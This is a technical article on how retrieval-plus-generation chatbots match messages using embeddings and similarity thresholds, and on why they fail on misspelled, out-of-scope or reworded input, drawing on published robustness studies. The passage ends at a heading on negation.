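# Brittleness and exploitable inputs in chatbots that retrieve and generate answers with embeddings

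## How a retrieval-plus-generation chatbot chooses its answer

A retrieval-plus-generation chatbot answers messages either with replies prepared beforehand or with new ones that a model composes word by word. Companies mostly use such chatbots for narrow subjects, such as reminders, insurance, online shopping or telephone sales. The stored questions, answers and passages make up the chatbot's *knowledge base*. When a message arrives, the program turns it into a list of numbers and looks for a stored question or passage with similar numbers. It then either returns the stored answer or has the model generate one.

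The chatbot uses the closeness of two embeddings as a proxy for similarity in meaning. This works for many ordinary questions, but it fails when a customer misspells a word, asks about something the knowledge base does not cover, or deliberately words a message so that its embedding is close to that of the wrong entry. A common result is a *false match*, in which the customer receives a stored answer to a different question.

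Hybrid chatbots use both retrieval and generation because each method has strengths the other lacks. *Challenges in Building Intelligent Open-domain Dialog Systems* (Huang, Zhu and Gao, 2020), a survey of conversational programs, explains that stored human replies are fluent and grammatical, but no store is ever large enough for open conversation. A generator can reply to anything, though often ungrammatically or irrelevantly. The survey uses one formula for both methods, in which the reply is the candidate Y with the highest score P(Y | X, C), where X is the message and C the conversation so far. A retrieval system takes its candidates from a dataset, while a generator can in principle pick any string of words from its vocabulary. *A Hybrid Retrieval-Generation Neural Conversation Model* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2019) adds that businesses like stored replies because developers can control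 and explain them much more easily than generated ones.

### From message to numbers

A Chinese telemarketing chatbot is a good example of the older design because *Chatbot Design Method Using Hybrid Word Vector Expression Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes every stage from raw text to reply. Its knowledge base was filled with question-and-answer material from commercial users, partly from a library of template dialogues for the industry and partly from real conversations between customers and service staff.

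The program first splits the text into words. Chinese writing lacks the spaces that mark most word boundaries in English, so the program compares different ways of splitting the string and keeps the most probable one. It estimates the probability of a split as P(w₁) × P(w₂) × … × P(wₘ), where P(w) is the number of times a word occurs in the corpus divided by the total number of words. Every factor is below 1, so splits with fewer, longer words tend to be more probable. A decision tree then tags the words as nouns, verbs and so on.

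The program then converts the text to numbers. The simplest representation is the *bag-of-words*, which ignores word order. It gives each word in the vocabulary its own position in a long vector and stores a 1 there if the text contains the word, or a count of how often it occurs. Because each word has a separate position, "loan" is exactly as far from "credit" as it is from "banana".

Raw counts also give too much weight to words that occur everywhere. *TF-IDF* (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects this by raising words that are frequent in one text and rare in the whole collection. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, the weight of a word is

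(m / M) × log(N / (n + 1)),

where m is how often the word occurs in the text, M the number of words in the text, N the number of texts in the collection and n the number of texts that contain the word. Suppose that a knowledge base holds 1,000 questions, that 9 of them contain "loan" and that 499 contain "need". With base-10 logarithms the second factor is 2 for "loan" and about 0.3 for "need". In a five-word message with one occurrence of each, the weights come to 0.4 and 0.06. The program then rescales the weights so that long texts gain no advantage. Zhang and colleagues added this step because their bot had been giving poor answers, among them replies that treated "not need" as "need".

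TF-IDF still leaves "loan" and "credit" unrelated. *Embeddings* deal with that. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word or a text, learned so that items used alike lie close together. Zhang and colleagues learn theirs with the *skip-gram* model, which exploits the fact that related words keep similar company. For each word w in the corpus, the training procedure takes the neighbouring words and also draws some unrelated words as negative examples. It then adjusts the vectors to make this product as large as possible:

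g(w) = ∏ ∏ p(u | c), taken over every neighbour c and every candidate u (the true word w and the negative examples),

with p(u | c) = σ(v(c) · θ(u)) if u is the true word, and 1 − σ(v(c) · θ(u)) if it is a negative example.

Here v(c) is the embedding of the neighbour, θ(u) is the model's second vector for each candidate, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The product grows when true pairs score high and false pairs score low, so words with similar neighbours tend to get similar embeddings. These vectors are also far shorter than bag-of-words vectors. *Natural Language Processing* (Singh, 2024), a set of university lecture slides, gives 50 to 500 positions as the usual range, whereas a TF-IDF vector needs one for every word in the vocabulary.

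To compare two texts, a program needs a single number. The usual choice is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors position by position, adds up the results, and divides by the product of their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and bag-of-words vectors with no words in common score 0.

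### A toy bot

A hypothetical chatbot has a knowledge base with one stored question, "I need a loan", and an answer that explains how to apply for one. It represents each text as a vector of ones and zeros that mark which words are present. If the cosine similarity between the user's message and the stored question is at least 0.8, the *similarity threshold*, the bot returns the stored answer. Otherwise, a model called the *fallback generator* writes the reply.

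A customer writes "I need a loan today". All four words of the stored text occur in the message, so the top of the fraction is 4. The lengths of the vectors are √4 and √5, so the score is 4/√20, or about 0.89, and the customer gets the stored answer. Another customer wants the same thing but writes "Could you lend me money". This message has no words in common with the stored text, so its score is 0 and it goes to the generator.

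Small changes in wording can also push a message below the threshold. "I need a loan today please" scores 0.82 and passes. Adding "Hello" to the start lowers the score to 0.76, so the customer doesn't get the stored answer. Embeddings should help match "lend" and "money" to "loan", since the three words appear in similar contexts.

### The telemarketing bot's decision, and its evidence

Zhang and colleagues combined word counts and embeddings in a *hybrid representation* to get both the sharpness of word counts and the tolerance of embeddings. Their bot compares the customer's message with the stored questions and returns the stored answer if the best match scores 0.8 or higher. They chose this threshold "after multiple experiments", which they do not describe.

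If no match in the knowledge base scores at least 0.8, an LSTM (long short-term memory network) writes the reply. It processes a sentence one word at a time and updates its memory at each step using c(t) = i(t) × c̃(t) + f(t) × c(t−1). The term c̃(t) holds the new material, the input gate i(t) sets how much of it enters, and the forget gate f(t) sets how much of the old memory stays. An output gate controls how much the memory influences the next word. In the design as described, the LSTM does not receive the matches that fall below the threshold, so even a match of 0.79 has no effect on the reply.

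The evidence that this works is thin. Zhang and colleagues compared bag-of-words alone with the hybrid by plotting the loss, a measure of a model's error on its training material, over 4,100 training steps. They conclude that the hybrid "can significantly improve the accuracy", but they give no accuracy figure, and a lower training loss doesn't show how often a customer with a new question gets the right answer. Their only other evidence is sample dialogues: some answers from the retrieval part, a generated reply, and a pair of answers before and after the TF-IDF weighting. They report no tests on messages outside the bot's subject or on adversarial input.

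Another team also could not rebuild the hybrid vector from their description. They select a first "central word", find the word closest to it, then the word closest to that one, and so on, skipping repeats. The chain can drift away from the first word's meaning, since each new word only has to be close to the previous one. They do not explain how to pick the first word, how long the chain should be, or whether to add, average or concatenate the resulting vectors. They also leave unclear where the word counts enter and how the words of a sentence become one vector. Their skip-gram formula describes training with negative examples, but their caption for the network diagram describes the output layer as a Huffman tree, which belongs to a different training method.

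The biggest gap is that Zhang and colleagues never define the "matching degree" that must reach 0.8. They mention that skip-gram similarity is based on Euclidean distance, but distance shrinks as two texts become more alike, so a rule of "0.8 or higher" needs a conversion they don't give. The toy bot uses cosine similarity because it is standard, but the telemarketing bot may have used a different measure.

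### Three ways of joining the parts

The telemarketing bot *switches at a threshold*. Better evidence for this arrangement comes from Alibaba's shopping assistant, which also had to handle small talk, around 5% of several million questions a day. *AliMe Chat* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a store of 9,164,834 question-and-answer pairs built from customer-service logs. For each message, a keyword search fetches ten candidates. A neural network then scores each stored answer by the average probability it assigns to the answer's words, given the customer's question. If the best score is at least 0.19, the customer gets that answer. Otherwise, a network of the same type writes a new one. The 0.19 threshold can't be meaningfully compared with the telemarketing bot's 0.8 because the two scores measure different things.

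On 600 test questions, the combined system gave an acceptable first answer 60.01% of the time, compared with 47.11% for retrieval alone and 52.02% for generation alone. It took 535 of its 600 replies from the store. A higher threshold would have given slightly better results, but Qiu and colleagues kept the lower one because stored answers were easier to control and interpret. However, the standard for "acceptable" was low, since it included answers that suited only certain contexts. In the live test, only 128 of the combined system's 1,047 answers earned the top mark.

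Another option is to *rank retrieved and generated replies together* and send the one that scores highest, rather than use a threshold to choose the source in advance. Yang and colleagues built such a system for Twitter and Foursquare conversations, with a neural ranker that scores all candidates from both sources. *Hybrid Generative-Retrieval Transformers for Dialogue Domain Adaptation* (Shalyminov, Sordoni and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that compares just two replies. A version of GPT-2, an early large language model, generates one reply and takes the other from the most similar earlier dialogue it finds. The model then estimates how likely each reply is to be the true next turn.

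That system won its competition, and retrieval helped it mainly when the stored dialogues came from the same task as the test dialogue. In that case, its score on BLEU-1, a measure of word overlap, rose from 11.33 without retrieval to 12.73 with it. When the stored dialogues came from a different task in the same domain, the score rose only from 10.21 to 10.39. The ranker also has an obvious weakness, because Shalyminov and colleagues trained it to tell the true reply from a random utterance, which is much easier to reject than a plausible wrong answer.

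The remaining option is to *give the retrieved text to the generator*. Huang and colleagues describe early versions in which a program retrieves a "prototype" reply and a second model edits it to fit the conversation. The modern form is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a large language model writes its answer from retrieved passages. RAG systems often find these passages with a *dense retriever*, a neural model that embeds queries and passages and ranks the passages by their closeness to the query. After a bad match, a chatbot with a threshold switch shows the customer the wrong stored answer verbatim, while a RAG chatbot gives the wrong passage to the language model, which may ignore it or turn it into a fluent wrong answer.

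RAG is in commercial use in 2026. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a deployed customer-service system that searches its stored questions by keyword and by embedding, merges the two lists, and has another model re-sort the result. The system still uses a ranker, but to sort evidence before a language model uses it. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025) presents a chatbot for consumer complaints that also uses the chat history. Its developers instruct the model to admit that it does not know when the knowledge base holds no answer. The modern system most similar to the telemarketing bot is probably the assistant in *Enterprise Sales Copilot* (2026), which supports insurance sellers during live calls. A language model picks the customer's question out of the conversation, a keyword search and a database query look for the facts without using embeddings, and a generator receives the combined results.

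Newer systems also use the threshold switch, usually with a much better generator. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *HybridRAG*, used a language model to write about 130,000 question-and-answer pairs in advance from a collection of PDF documents. If a new question is close enough to a stored one, with a threshold of 0.9 for example, the user gets the stored answer. If not, the system falls back on RAG, and a language model writes an answer from the passages behind the three closest pairs. In a benchmark test, not a live service, HybridRAG cut the average response time from 1.69 to 0.93 seconds and slightly improved the answers with one of the two models tested.

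Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 increased the share of test questions covered by stored answers from 13% to 80%, and made responses faster but worse. The telemarketing bot's stored text came from the companies' own templates and staff, whereas in Kim and colleagues' system a language model wrote it and, as far as they describe the process, no person checked each pair.

RAG systems can use thresholds to control what reaches the generator. In *Never Come Up Empty* (2025), a study of assistance for software developers, the search starts with a threshold of 0.9 and lowers it step by step to 0.5. It found material for 31.9% of new questions at 0.8 and for 76.5% at 0.7.

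There is a decent case for using the language model sparingly. *KumbhDoot* (2026), a design for an assistant at mass gatherings, argues that in a small, well-kept domain a generative model adds cost, delay and risk of error without making the answers more correct. The assistant answers a question about bathing dates with a record from the knowledge base in a fixed format, and uses the language model for requests such as an elderly traveller's plan for the day of arrival. The paper also warns that the closest record is not always the one the user meant, and that a retrieved record may itself be wrong.

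The systems of Yang and of Shalyminov, from 2019 and 2020, choose between a stored and a generated reply by ranking the finished replies together. It is unclear whether current products still do this.

### Three kinds of difficult input

The messages that cause trouble fall into three kinds, and it pays to keep them apart because they fail for different reasons.

*Noisy* input is a legitimate question in an unexpected form, such as one that is misspelled, abbreviated, or in a mixture of languages. The right stored answer exists, but the noise moves the message away from it. The toy bot finds only two words in common between "I ned a laon" and the stored question, so it scores the message 0.5 and sends it to the generator.

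An *out-of-scope message* is one that the assistant was not built to answer. It may be spelled correctly. No stored answer is right, so any match is a false match. For example, the toy bot gives "I need a library loan" a score of 0.89, the same as "I need a loan today", and tells a user who wants a library book how to borrow money.

*Crafted* input is a message that someone has shaped to get a particular reply, knowing or guessing how the bot measures similarity. This takes no skill against the toy bot, because the sender only has to copy the four stored words and add one or two others. The sender might want an official-looking answer to a question the company never meant to answer. If the bot keeps a semantic cache, which stores earlier model answers and reuses them for similar queries, the sender might also hope that the wrong answer reaches other people.

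Real traffic mixes the first two kinds. *Production Ready Chatbots* (Tammewar, Pamecha and colleagues, 2018) describes a reminder service by the Indian company Haptik that matched messages to stored phrases by cosine similarity over TF-IDF vectors. It could not handle about 30% of chats. Some users wrote things like "Can u plz wake me up", others strayed from the expected conversation, and one asked in a mixture of Hindi and English for a site to download Hollywood films. Adding a neural fallback generator raised the share of chats completed without human help from 69.23% to 77.11%, averaged over five days.

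That is a real improvement with real users, but the single percentage doesn't show which kind of input improved. A chat counts as a success only if the bot completes a task such as setting a reminder, so a correct refusal to find a film site doesn't count, even though it is the best possible reply. Tammewar and colleagues also limited the system's reliance on the generator. If the generator sends too many replies in a row, or too many apologies, the system passes the conversation to a human.

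The remedies also conflict. A bot that accepts weaker matches to handle more spelling mistakes will also accept more out-of-scope messages. Crafted input needs a separate test, because average performance with ordinary customers reveals little about how the bot handles someone who can try twenty wordings and keep the one that works. Qiu et al., Tammewar et al. and Zhang et al. all report how their bots handled ordinary conversation, but none reports a test with crafted messages.

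## Unknown, misspelled and reworded input

A chatbot can only compare words for which it has a representation. Its vocabulary comes from the texts its developers had when they built it, but customers also use misspellings, slang, new product names and error codes that those texts did not contain. Each of these is an *out-of-vocabulary word*, and the program needs a rule for handling such words before it can calculate similarity.

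### What the program does with a word it does not know

A program can drop an unknown word, replace it with one symbol shared by all unknown words, build a representation from its characters, or split it into shorter pieces that are in the program's vocabulary. The toy bot has so far given each new word its own position in the vector instead, which is why adding "today" lowered the score.

Suppose the toy bot drops unknown words instead, and knows only the four words of its stored question, "I need a loan". Two customers write "I need a laon" and "I need a kidney". Both messages are reduced to "I need a" and score 3/(√3 × √4), or about 0.87. This is above the threshold of 0.8, so the bot sends both customers instructions for applying for a loan. If the bot gives each unknown word a new position, both messages score 3/(√4 × √4) = 0.75 and go to the fallback generator. The two messages get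 equal scores under either rule, so changing the threshold can't separate them.

Dropping unknown words raises the score of "Hello I need a loan today please" to 1, from 0.76 when each unknown word had its own position. But "I need a library loan" also scores 1, so the false match gets worse. "Could you lend me money" loses all its words and becomes a vector of zeros. The cosine formula then divides by zero, so the developers need a separate rule for messages with no known words.

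Replacing every unknown word with the same symbol also gives both customers a score of 0.75, but it can cause false matches when a stored question contains an unknown word. If the company adds "I need a FlexiLoan" to the knowledge base without updating the vocabulary, the bot stores it as "I need a" followed by the symbol. The bot converts "I need a kidney" to the same text, because "kidney" is also unknown, and gives the match a score of 1.

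Comparing characters preserves some of the information that these rules discard. One simple method breaks each word into pairs of neighbouring letters, with a marker at the start and end. "Loan" and "laon" then share two of their five pairs, the first and last, while "loan" and "kidney" share none. If the bot compares whole messages by their letter pairs, the misspelled request scores 0.79 and the kidney request 0.62, so a threshold of 0.7 separates them. But "I need a loaf" also passes that threshold, and its score of 0.86 is higher than the misspelling's.

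| Rule for unknown words | "I need a laon" | "I need a kidney" | "I need a loaf" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Use one shared symbol | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Give each a new position | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Compare letter pairs | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

Most current language models split words into pieces. Their vocabularies hold tens of thousands of common words and word fragments, along with single characters or bytes, so they can represent any string and no word is strictly out of vocabulary. But a misspelling still replaces a familiar piece with an unfamiliar sequence. A model might split "laon" into "la" and "on", for example. The model computes an embedding from all the pieces of the message together, so the surrounding words can help to indicate the intended meaning, but how close the result is to "loan" depends on the model's training data.

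### Joining general and domain embeddings

Before these models became standard, developers often tried to fill the gaps in a general vocabulary with embeddings trained on their own domain. Dong and Huang (2018), in *Enhance Word Representation for Out-of-Vocabulary on Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus*, did this for about a million two-person conversations about Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. The conversations contain 823,057 distinct tokens, including both ordinary words and strings such as "/dev/sdb1". GloVe, a popular set of embeddings trained on general text, covered only about a quarter of them.

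The method appends 100 numbers from embeddings trained on the Ubuntu conversations to the 300 numbers that GloVe gives for a word. It fills in zeros for either source if that source lacks the word, so a word missing from both gets 400 zeros. A small added network also reads each word letter by letter in both directions and produces another vector from its spelling.

The Ubuntu test was to pick the true next message in a conversation from ten candidates. The original model, which used GloVe alone, put the right one first 69.6% of the time. The character network raised this to 71.7%, and the joined embeddings raised it to 73.4%. Using the character network with fastText instead of GloVe gave 71.9%; fastText builds vectors for unknown words from short sequences of letters. The joined vectors also helped in a much simpler program, closer to the toy bot, that averages the word vectors of a text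 and ranks replies by cosine similarity. The nine wrong candidates in the test were random messages, so the task was easier than choosing between similar support answers.

It is not clear how much of the gain came from technical vocabulary. The joined embeddings covered 99.18% of the running text, compared with 87.32% for GloVe. However, 10.9% of the running text consists of two tags that mark the end of a message and the end of a speaker's turn, and GloVe has no vectors for them. Words other than these tags therefore account for only about one percentage point of the added coverage. Removing the tags lowered the score of the version with GloVe and the character network from 71.7% to 68.3%. Some of the improvement may come from giving the tags proper vectors, and Dong and Huang report no test that separates this effect from that of technical vocabulary.

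About 72% of the distinct tokens still had no word embedding. These tokens make up less than 1% of the running text, but a rare error code may be the only thing that distinguishes one support question from another. The character network helps somewhat, though Dong and Huang point out that it can't infer from spelling that "car" and "bmw" are related. They considered characters unsuitable for Chinese, and used only the joined embeddings on conversations from the Chinese social network Douban, where the share of cases in which a correct reply ranked first rose from 40.7% to 43.3%.

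### Known words with the wrong meaning, and text without spaces

An embedding can misrepresent a specialist word even when the vocabulary contains it. Ubuntu users "kill" a program to stop it and "mount" a disk to use it. General embeddings have vectors for both words, but those vectors mostly reflect how the words are used in news, fiction and everyday writing. Because both words are in the vocabulary, a check for unknown words does not detect the problem.

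Joining two embeddings brings in the domain sense without removing the general one. If both parts have length 1, the cosine similarity of two joined vectors is the average of the similarities in each part:

cos = (u · u′ + v · v′) / 2,

where u and u′ are the general vectors of the two words and v and v′ their domain vectors. Suppose that "kill" and "stop" have a similarity of 0.2 in general text and 0.8 in the support conversations. The joined vectors give 0.5. A neural network such as Dong and Huang's can learn to give the domain part more weight, but a program that simply calculates the cosine cannot.

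In Chinese and other languages written without spaces, the program can also introduce wrong words itself when it splits the text. The characters 研究生命 usually mean "study life" (研究 / 生命), but a program could split them into "graduate student" and "fate" (研究生 / 命). Every later step then uses the wrong words, so the bag-of-words marks the wrong positions and the program looks up the wrong embeddings.

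The telemarketing bot keeps the most probable split, which makes it particularly likely to split new names wrongly. A product name that never occurs in the corpus has a probability of 0, and so does any split that contains it. The program will therefore always break the name into shorter words from its dictionary, unless the developers add the name to the dictionary or assign unseen words a small probability. Typing errors can have a similar effect. Many people enter Chinese by typing the sound and choosing from a list of characters, so a slip often produces a real character with the same sound, which may combine with neighbouring characters to form an unintended word.

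### How much changed wording hurts current retrievers

Dense retrievers built on large language models handle misspellings much better than older ones, but they still have trouble with reworded queries. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, compared eight retrievers on four collections of questions. Two were older models, Contriever and BGE-M3. Three were general-purpose models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen3, Linq and GTE) that receive a short description of the task along with the query. The other three were similar models specialised for queries that require reasoning.

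The researchers changed each question in five ways:

- *Misspelling* alters one keyword of more than three letters, for example by deleting a letter or swapping two.
- *Reordering* swaps two words.
- *Synonymizing* replaces one content word with a dictionary synonym or with its nearest neighbour in a set of embeddings.
- *Paraphrasing* rewrites the question with a language model, or translates it into another language and back.
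- *Naturalizing* removes words such as "the" and "does", leaving something like a keyword search.

They repeated the experiment with five random seeds and measured the results with *nDCG@10* (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results), which is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top. In its simplest form, a relevant passage at rank r contributes 1/log₂(r + 1), and the total is divided by the highest possible total. If there is only one relevant passage, the score is 1 when that passage comes first, 0.63 when it comes second, 0.29 when it comes tenth, and 0 when it comes any lower. The drop caused by a change is expressed as a percentage of the original score.

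The differences were largest on MS MARCO, a collection of real queries to the Bing search engine. One misspelled word lowered Contriever's score by about 42%, from 40.7 to about 24 on a scale of 0 to 100. BGE-M3 lost about 17%, and the three general-purpose models lost only 6% to 12%. Model size alone doesn't explain the smaller losses, because two of the reasoning models, DIVER and ReasonEmbed, lost roughly 27%. Li and colleagues suggest that training on large amounts of untidy web text may help, but they have not shown that it does.

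Synonyms reduced every model's score on MS MARCO by 22% to 27%, paraphrases by 13% to 20%, and removing the small words by 3% to 10%. The effect of synonyms is surprising at first, since embeddings are used mainly to match different words with similar meanings.

The synonym result probably overstates how badly retrievers handle sensible rewording. In one example, the program turned "when did the apple iphone se come out" into "when did the apple iphone se arriving out", which a customer is unlikely to write. In a paraphrase example, "king from tekken", a video game character, became "the King of Tekken". Such changes sometimes damage the question, so a drop in the score reflects both the retriever's weakness and errors in the rewriting.

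Question length also matters. MS MARCO queries average 6 words, so changing one word affects a large part of the query. HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one passage, average 17.6 words, and paraphrasing them reduced performance by only about 3%. Many customer messages are as short as MS MARCO queries, so the larger losses on short queries are probably the better guide for a chatbot.

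On Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, the older model Contriever lost only about 3% when two words were swapped, less than several of the newer models. One possible explanation is that many language models process text from left to right, so moving a word changes how they represent everything after it. GTE, which processes text in both directions, was relatively stable. But when Li and colleagues converted a small Qwen3 model to process text in both directions and trained it further, the gains were limited, so the explanation remains unproven.

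All these figures measure changes in ranking, but in a chatbot with a similarity threshold, a misspelling can block the right answer without changing the ranking. If it lowers the best match from 0.83 to 0.78, the right stored question may still come first, but the toy bot will not return its answer. The nDCG score would not drop in this case, so the 6% to 12% for the better models can't be read as the share of customers whose messages would fall below a threshold.

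### From a worse search to a worse answer

In a RAG system, the language model sees the customer's original message as well as the retrieved passages, so it could in principle recover from a spelling mistake. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) measured how often changes in spelling and wording harm the final answer. They tested two retrievers and nine language models on four question sets. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the questions to be less formal, harder to read or more polite. The researchers also added typos, with a 20% chance for each word, and made another version by translating the questions into Afrikaans and back.

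With the newer of the two retrievers, and averaged over the nine models, typos reduced the share of answers containing the correct string by 8% to 21%, depending on the question set. Translation reduced it by 22% to 34%, informal wording by 7% to 19%, and polite wording by 4% to 10%. These are relative losses, so a 20% reduction takes a share of 50% down to 40%.

Cao and colleagues interpret the translation result as evidence that RAG is more sensitive to changes in sentence structure than to surface errors. Another possible reason is that translation damaged names. One translated question changed the ship "HMS Blankney" to "HMS Blankey", and the human check of the rewrites allowed up to two changed characters in a name. The largest loss from translation, 34%, was on PopQA, a set of questions about particular people and things, where a damaged name can make the search retrieve the wrong page.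 A company's chatbot has the same weakness if customers ask about products by name.

The scoring method also affects some of the results. For the largest Qwen model in the experiment, informal wording on MS MARCO lowered the score by 21% under string matching, but by only 4% when another language model judged the answers. The model had apparently given many acceptable answers in different words. Typos on PopQA lowered the score by about the same amount under both methods (19% and 21%), so the scoring method doesn't explain that loss.

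Most of the damage from typos seems to happen during the search. On PopQA, the changed questions lowered the performance of RAG systems by 22.5% on average, but that of language models answering from memory by only 10.8%. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) separated search from answer generation more directly by testing the language models with no passages, with only the correct passages, and with whatever a real retriever found. When the models had the correct passages, they mostly recovered from typos, especially when only 10% of the words were affected.

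Other changes can affect the generator more than the search. In the biomedical questions that Perçin and colleagues tested, vague wording and unnecessary detail hurt the final answers even when retrieval changed little. The correlations they found between each stage and the final result were weak (0.40 or less), but their method can help a developer decide what to fix. If the model answers well when given the correct passages but badly in the full system, fixing the search is likely to help more than buying a larger model.

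Larger language models gave mixed results in Cao and colleagues' tests. On PopQA, the loss from hard-to-read wording fell from 22% with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 16% with the 72-billion-parameter version, but the loss for translated questions grew. Looking further down the list of search results was more promising, because many of the right passages had only slipped down the ranking. With Contriever, typos reduced the share of correct passages found by 22% among the first five results but by only 12% among the first hundred. Using a second model to re-sort the results improved answers to the changed questions by 8.5% and to the originals by 1.8%.

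In *adaptive RAG*, the language model controls whether anything is retrieved and can write a series of search queries, so rewording a question can also change whether the system searches at all. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, for which 12 people rewrote 600 questions, producing two versions of each. For one 32-billion-parameter model, these rewrites changed the decision about whether to search in up to 55% of cases.

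With Contriever as its retriever, the same model correctly answered 59.2% of the original questions that required several facts, 45.8% of the misspelled versions and 43.4% of the human rewrites. The misspellings were severe, with one question beginning "Who is ght childer ar the directer", but ordinary rewording can do as much harm. The human rewrites were usually shorter than the originals and left out details that had helped the model plan its searches. For a question about the film *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, the model started with nearly the same searches for both versions, but with the human rewrite it later searched for the director of a Korean film and missed the evidence.

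Jang and colleagues collected human rewrites for only 100 questions in each set, and the writers had seen the original questions, so their wording may differ from what someone would type unprompted. Even so, their test is the closest of these to how people ask for the same thing in different ways.

### Training on typos and correcting them

Developers can train a retriever on misspelled queries so that it learns to place them near the right passages. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *QE-RAG*, took a dense retriever called BGE and trained one copy on ordinary questions and another on a set in which 20% of the questions contained errors. For each misspelled query q′ with its correct passage d⁺ and a set of wrong passages d⁻, the training procedure minimises

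L = −log [ exp(sim(q′, d⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(q′, d⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(q′, d⁻)/τ) ) ].

Here sim is cosine similarity, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly the procedure concentrates on the closest wrong passages. The loss falls when the misspelled query moves closer to its correct passage and further from the others, so the method doesn't need to recover the correct spelling.

They also tried correcting the query before answering. One version simply asked the language model to correct it. Another used the typo-trained retriever to find related passages, then gave them to a language model specially trained to use them to correct queries. The passages can supply the spelling of an unusual name that the model doesn't know.

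The table shows F1 scores averaged over six question sets and two language models. F1 measures the word overlap between the generated answer and the correct one. The last column is a rough estimate of the score on the misspelled questions alone, assuming the other 80% scored the same as in the test without errors.

| Method | No errors | Errors in 20% of questions | Misspelled questions alone (estimate) |
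|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 41.84 | 38.04 | 23 |
| Language model corrects every query | 27.93 | 26.89 | 23 |
| Typo-trained retriever | 42.33 | 39.09 | 26 |
| Typo-trained retriever and trained corrector | 42.33 | 40.16 | 31 |

Ordinary RAG lost nearly half its score on the misspelled questions. Typo-aware training recovered a little of this loss, and the trained corrector recovered considerably more, without lowering the average score on correctly spelled questions. On HotpotQA, which supplied the training questions, one of the language models scored about one point lower on correctly spelled questions with the typo-trained retriever. Training and testing used the same kinds of artificial error, so the benefit may be smaller for mistakes that real customers make.

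Asking the model to correct every query lowered the score on clean questions by a third and did not improve the estimated score on misspelled ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures in the QE-RAG experiments to *overcorrection*, in which the model replaces unusual but correct wording with something more common. The size of the loss may not be typical, because the two models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model with a better prompt might leave more of the correct queries unchanged. Asking the model instead to consider possible errors while answering made almost no difference. With errors in 20% of questions, the score was 37.94, compared with 38.04 for ordinary RAG.

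A spelling corrector can solve the toy bot's problem, which no threshold could. It changes "laon" to "loan" and leaves "kidney" unchanged, so the borrower's message scores 1 and the patient's stays at 0.75. But if its dictionary lacks "loam", it may also change "I need a loam" to "I need a loan", so that the bot sends a gardener to the credit department.

Product names and codes carry the same risk, because they often look like misspellings of something else. Perçin and colleagues note that spelling checkers often flag "agentic", which only recently became common in discussions of AI. Codes are even harder to handle, because if a customer asks about error E140 and the knowledge base contains only E104, a corrector that picks the nearest known string will change the code, and the search will return a confident match for the wrong error. None of these experiments measures how often this happens.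 A cautious design would protect known names and anything that looks like a code from correction, search with both the original and the corrected message, and ask the customer to clarify when the two searches lead to different answers.

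## Meaning lost when a message becomes one vector

The telemarketing bot treated "not need" as "need" even though both words were in its vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues attributed the error to their original weighting method, which gave "need" a high weight because it occurred so often.

The toy bot makes the same mistake. "I do not need a loan" contains the four words of the stored question and two others, so it scores 4/√24, or 0.82, if all six words are in the bot's vocabulary. That is above the 0.8 threshold, so the bot explains how to apply for a loan even though the user said they don't need one. "I really do need a loan" also scores 0.82, so no threshold can separate the two messages.

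Embeddings may not solve this problem, because the program still compresses a whole message into one list of numbers, and a word that reverses the meaning may hardly change that list.

### From many vectors to one

A neural retriever first computes a vector for each word or word piece in a text. It then combines these into a single vector, a step called *pooling*. There are three common methods:

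- *Average pooling* takes the mean of all the vectors.
- *Special-token pooling* adds an artificial marker to the text, usually at the start, and keeps only the marker's vector, which training has shaped to represent the whole text.
- *Last-token pooling* keeps only the vector of the final piece.

According to Li and colleagues, older retrievers typically represent a text with the vector of a special token or an average of its token vectors. Retrievers built on large language models usually use the last token's vector or an average. Many of these models process text from left to right, so only the last position can draw on the entire text. Li and colleagues used each model's default method, so their results don't show which method preserves meaning best.

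Simple averaging makes it easy to see why one word has so little effect. Suppose that every word vector has length 1 and that different words have a cosine similarity of 0. If a program adds one new word to a text of m different words, the cosine similarity between the old and new averages is

cos = √(m / (m + 1)).

When "not" is added to a four-word message, the similarity between the old and new vectors is 0.89. For a 113-word passage it is 0.996, so adding "not" to a long passage barely changes its vector.

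Modern retrievers let the words in a text influence each other's vectors before pooling, so "need" can get a different vector when "not" comes before it. A single vector can reflect negation, but only if the model has learned the distinction in training. If most of the wrong passages used in training are about other subjects, the model can perform well in training by representing the subject without representing whether the passage affirms or denies something.

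### Why opposites get similar embeddings

Words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts. A bank can "approve" or "reject" an application, and a customer can "increase" or "reduce" a credit limit. The skip-gram model learns from neighbouring words, so it moves the vectors of such pairs in similar directions. It learns that "raise" and "increase" are related in the same way, and nothing else in its training distinguishes synonyms from opposites.

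Embeddings can make a false match more likely. Suppose a knowledge base contains the question "Can I increase my credit limit" and a customer asks "Can I reduce my credit limit". Five of the six words are the same, so a bag-of-words comparison gives a score of 5/6, or 0.83. If "increase" and "reduce" have a similarity of 0.7 and all other pairs of different words have a similarity of 0, averaged embeddings give 5.7/6, or 0.95. The two verbs are related, and including that relation in the score raises it for the wrong answer.

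### Testing negation and exclusion

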